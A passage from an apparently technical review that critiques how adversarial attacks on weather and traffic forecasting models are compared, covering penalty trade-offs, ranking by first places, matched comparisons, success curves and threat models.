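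Making an attack more realistic weakens it only a little at first, but then a lot. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.00001 removes 95% of the spatial change and adds only 21% to the in-target error. The last step, from 0.0001 to 0.001, multiplies the in-target error by 3.6, and the attack then hardly moves the forecast towards its target (this reference's own calculations).

Deng and colleagues write that both forecast errors rise substantially once the penalty reaches 0.00001, but the out-target error is lowest at that value. They used a weaker penalty, 0.000001, for their main comparison. Using 0.00001 instead would have increased the in-target error by 17% but improved the other four scores, cutting the spatial change by a factor of more than eight. FABLE can therefore achieve a better trade-off than its published scores indicate, at least on this dataset.

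Without the penalty, FABLE scores worse than ALA on realism. Its spatial change is three times ALA's published score of 0.0462 and exceeds even the 0.1208 for random noise, and its temporal change is also larger than ALA's. FABLE's gain in realism, like its closeness, therefore probably comes from the penalty, which the baselines didn't have. The penalty doesn't explain FABLE's low out-target error, which is 1.36 even without it, compared with 2.40 for ALA. These comparisons come from two experiments that give slightly different scores for the same FABLE settings, but the gaps are much larger than that discrepancy.

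### Five ways to distribute the changes

FABLE applies a wavelet transform along time and the two dimensions of the map. This produces eight components, ranging from one that is smooth in every direction to one that is detailed in every direction. Each component can have its own penalty weight, and a lower weight lets the attack change that component more.

Deng and colleagues tried five sets of weights on temperature forecasts for ten US cities. Setting 1 gave the attack the most freedom to change fine detail, and each later setting moved the changes further towards the smooth components. Setting 1 had the best closeness and realism but the worst faithfulness. For the main comparison, they chose weights of 0.8 for components with detail in one direction, 0.5 for those with detail in two and 0.2 for those with detail in all three.

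Setting 5 is also the only one that penalises changes to the smoothest component, so a difference between settings 4 and 5 could come from either change. The tuning was unequal too, because the baselines had no weights like FABLE's to tune. Deng and colleagues say they ran attacks only on test data, so they seem to have chosen those weights on the same kind of data they used to compare the attacks (this reference's inference).

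Deng and colleagues prove a theorem on autocorrelation as well as the one on closeness. If changes to a signal's detail and to its smooth part have the same size limit, the worst-case damage to its autocorrelation is no greater from changing the detail than from changing the smooth part. FABLE doesn't meet this condition because it lets the detail change more.

### Counting first places

Deng and colleagues summarised the results by counting how often each attack came first or second across four datasets and five measures, or 20 comparisons in all. FABLE came first in 11 and ALA in five. Four of FABLE's first places were for closeness, three for out-target error, three for temporal change and one for spatial change, but none were for in-target error.

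An attacker who leaves the input unchanged would win all of these comparisons, because the forecast wouldn't change anywhere and four of the five measures would be a perfect zero. Only the in-target error would show that the attack had no effect. The table shows the published count and the same count with "do nothing" as a seventh method. The last two columns are this reference's own calculation, and they assume that at least two attacks on each dataset came closer to the target than the original forecast did.

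| Method | First | Second | First, with "do nothing" | Second, with "do nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 16 | 0 |
| ALA | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| TAAOWPF | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| FABLE | 11 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| STPGD | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FABLE doesn't rank first on any measure, and a method with no effect wins easily. Yet FABLE removed most of the in-target error on the NLDAS temperature data, so its ranking doesn't make it a bad attack. Weighting the five measures equally puts 80% of the weight on measures that favor attacks that do less. The measures of closeness, spatial change and temporal change also tend to fall together, as they do when the penalty rises, so the count credits small changes three times.

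Counting first places also ignores the size of each win. On ERA5 temperature, FABLE's first place for spatial change (0.0018 against 0.0019) counted the same as ALA's for in-target error (0.63 against 3.05). On precipitation, FABLE took three first places even though it got no closer to the target than random noise did.

A better rule would compare the remaining measures only among attacks that move the forecast close enough to the target. For example, an evaluator could require an attack to remove 80% of the unaltered forecast's error relative to the target.

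### Matching attacks before comparing them

Once attacks have passed, an evaluator can hold one quantity fixed and compare another. The following example uses NLDAS temperature data, and its calculations are original to this reference.

One option is to compare the success of attacks whose perturbations are the same size. Setting the same cap isn't enough, because attacks can still make changes of very different sizes under it, so *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares attacks on image classifiers at the same actual size. FABLE and ALA have nearly equal closeness scores here, at 0.0140 and 0.0149. ALA has 3% lower in-target error and 26% smaller spatial change, while FABLE has 45% lower out-target error and 18% smaller temporal change. At nearly equal size, the two attacks therefore hit the target about equally well, and FABLE's main advantage is that it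 disturbs the rest of the forecast less.

The evaluator can also compare the sizes of the perturbations at a fixed success level. TAAOWPF has an in-target error of 0.4114, which lies between two rows of FABLE's penalty table. Interpolating between them gives FABLE a closeness of about 0.0105 at that error, less than a third of TAAOWPF's 0.0348, so FABLE is clearly better here. FABLE can't be matched with ALA in the same way, because ALA's error of 0.3631 is lower than any in the table. FABLE's lowest error is 0.3786, reached with no penalty, and at that setting it changes the input twice as much as ALA does. FABLE might still change the input less than ALA at a less demanding success level, but ALA has only one published result on this dataset, and a smaller budget or a penalty could have reduced its changes too.

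Success has to be measured in a way that shows differences between attacks. In the experiments by Ueyama and colleagues, the rival attack and the guided method at scale 7,500 both had a success rate of 100%, but the rival attack removed 95% of the rain and the guided method 80%. The rival attack may have had a larger effect elsewhere partly because it removed this extra rain. A fairer test would lower its budget until it also removed 80%, but Ueyama and colleagues ran it at only one budget.

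Average perturbation sizes can also mislead if they cover only successful cases, as in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019). Suppose attack A succeeds in 50 easy cases with perturbations of size 1, while attack B succeeds in the same cases at the same size and in 50 hard cases at size 3. B's average is 2 and A's is 1, although B is at least as good in every case (this report's own example). *Smooth Adversarial Examples* also shows a photograph for which a smooth perturbation is larger than a standard one but is invisible even when magnified. Matching attacks by norm could therefore favour the one that is easier to notice.

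### Comparing whole curves

The best attack at a fixed perturbation size can differ from the best at a fixed success level, as *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found for image classifiers. Plotting success against size avoids choosing a single point of comparison. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends such curves and advises extending them until the attack succeeds every time. If an attack with no size limit still fails, the evaluator has probably applied it incorrectly.

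Rankings can change a great deal with the point chosen for comparison. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked defended image classifiers at ten attack budgets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places as the L2 budget changed. The choice of norm also mattered, as the classifier that ranked first under L-infinity ranked sixteenth under L2. These are rankings of defences, but rankings of attacks could change in the same way.

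Scionis and colleagues use the area under each curve to get a single ranking. An evaluator then doesn't have to choose one budget, but does have to choose the range of budgets to include, because the area can otherwise count budgets that no real attacker could use. For weather data, an evaluator could stop the curve at the largest error that a forecasting centre would overlook.

An evaluator who doesn't want to weight the measures can discard every attack that another attack beats on all of them. On NLDAS temperature, ALA beats TAAOWPF, STPGD, FGSM and random noise on all five measures, so only ALA and FABLE remain. But each added measure makes it harder to discard an attack, because another attack must beat it on that measure too. On precipitation, the rule discards only random noise. FGSM remains because it has the smallest spatial change, even though it has the worst in-target error of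 the six (this reference's own calculation). Leaving the data unchanged also passes the rule on every dataset, so the rule needs a minimum success level too.

### Hard limits or weighted penalties?

A hard limit is easy to check, and success at the target can't compensate for breaking it. However, it doesn't distinguish among the perturbations it allows. For example, FABLE's cap of about 53 K on ERA5 temperature treats a change of 52 K like a change of 1 K. A weighted penalty, which FABLE also uses, does distinguish between them, but the attack can still make a large change if the gain at the target is big enough.

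A penalty weight chosen for one dataset is hard to reuse on another. FABLE's objective averages the forecast error over all values but doesn't average the changes to the input. If the grid has four times as many points and the typical change stays the same, the penalty doubles while the forecast term doesn't change (this reference's own calculation). A weight of 0.000001 therefore restricts changes more on a finer grid.

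Another approach is to apply the penalty when scoring the attack. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) counts a perturbation in full up to a threshold distance from the original. Beyond the threshold, its weight falls to a tenth at twice that distance and then approaches zero without reaching it, so even an impossible input adds something to the score. The threshold wouldn't suit raw weather data, because it depends on the median of each variable. The median temperature in the ERA5 data is 283 in kelvin and 10 in degrees Celsius, so changing the units would move the threshold (this reference's own observation).

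The stage at which an evaluator applies a limit can matter more than the kind of limit. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that assess loans and detect fraud. Genuine loan records obey rules, such as the formula that determines the monthly instalment. When Zeng and colleagues let the attack ignore these rules and then discarded the invalid records, an average of only 3.7 valid records changed the model's decision, so an evaluator who stopped there would have thought the model almost immune. When they built the rules into the search and barred changes to fields outside the attacker's control, the average rose to 2,832.3 with the same perturbation budget.

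Image attacks show the same effect. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports that enforcing a limit on each pixel during the search raised the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with clipping the finished perturbation.

Filtering could mislead evaluators of weather attacks in the same way. If an evaluator checked WAAPO's perturbations for hydrostatic balance and rejected nearly all of them, the result would show that WAAPO produces unbalanced states. It would not rule out a successful balanced attack, because WAAPO does not search for one. The same caution applies to *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which took attacks on software that detects network intrusions and moved the altered inputs to valid values. This reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. Attacks designed to produce valid values from the start might have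 lost less of their severity.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) builds several rules into the search with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that typically raises the weight on a rule while the perturbation breaks it. The evaluator then sets a tolerance for each rule instead of choosing the weights. This would suit the atmosphere's balance relations, which real data satisfy only approximately.

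### Worst case or practical threat?

How strictly to limit an attack depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons for limiting an attacker: the limits reflect what is possible in practice, and they keep the test meaningful, since an attacker without limits can usually defeat any defence. In forecasting, an unlimited attacker could replace today's weather data with the conditions that preceded a past hurricane, and even a perfect model would then forecast a hurricane.

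An attack used to estimate the worst case should have few limits, with full knowledge of the model, control over every grid value and a thorough search. Its failure is more informative than its success. An attack used to assess a practical threat should have the limits of a particular attacker. Success is then alarming, and it is more informative than failure, which may mean only that this attacker was too weak.

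Realistic limits can be looser than norm limits. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* drops the norm cap from its physics-aware attack, on the grounds that someone who controls a sensor can report any plausible speed. The attack instead penalises readings that disagree with neighbouring sensors or change abruptly. When Graph WaveNet was used to forecast Bay Area traffic, the norm-limited attack raised the error at five targeted sensors from 1.9 to 6.1 miles per hour, while the physics-aware attack raised it to 41.1. The physics-aware attack also altered the sensors next to the targets, so the gap isn't due to the different limits alone.

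The choice of test also affects which defence looks best. Training the model on norm-limited attacks reduced the error only from 41.1 to 39.7, whereas training it on the physics-aware attack reduced it to 14.3. Averaging over the whole network would have hidden most of the damage, because an extra error of 39 miles per hour at five of 325 sensors raises the average by only about 0.6 miles per hour (this reference's own calculation).

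The weather attacks mix two purposes, modelling a practical threat and testing the worst case. Imgrund and colleagues base their budget on a single satellite, as a practical threat model would, but they also let the attacker control every grid value, which only fits a worst-case test. Running the attack twice would separate the two purposes. The attacker would control the grid freely in one run, and in the other could use only the patterns that one satellite's data could produce through assimilation. The difference between the results would measure how much protection the observing system provides.

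Attacks with different purposes shouldn't be ranked together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates aren't comparable when attackers have different abilities or goals. Imgrund and colleagues push a wind forecast as high as they can within a small perturbation limit, while FABLE is designed to match a chosen temperature under a very loose limit. Even a perfect score for one attack wouldn't show how well it could do the other's task.
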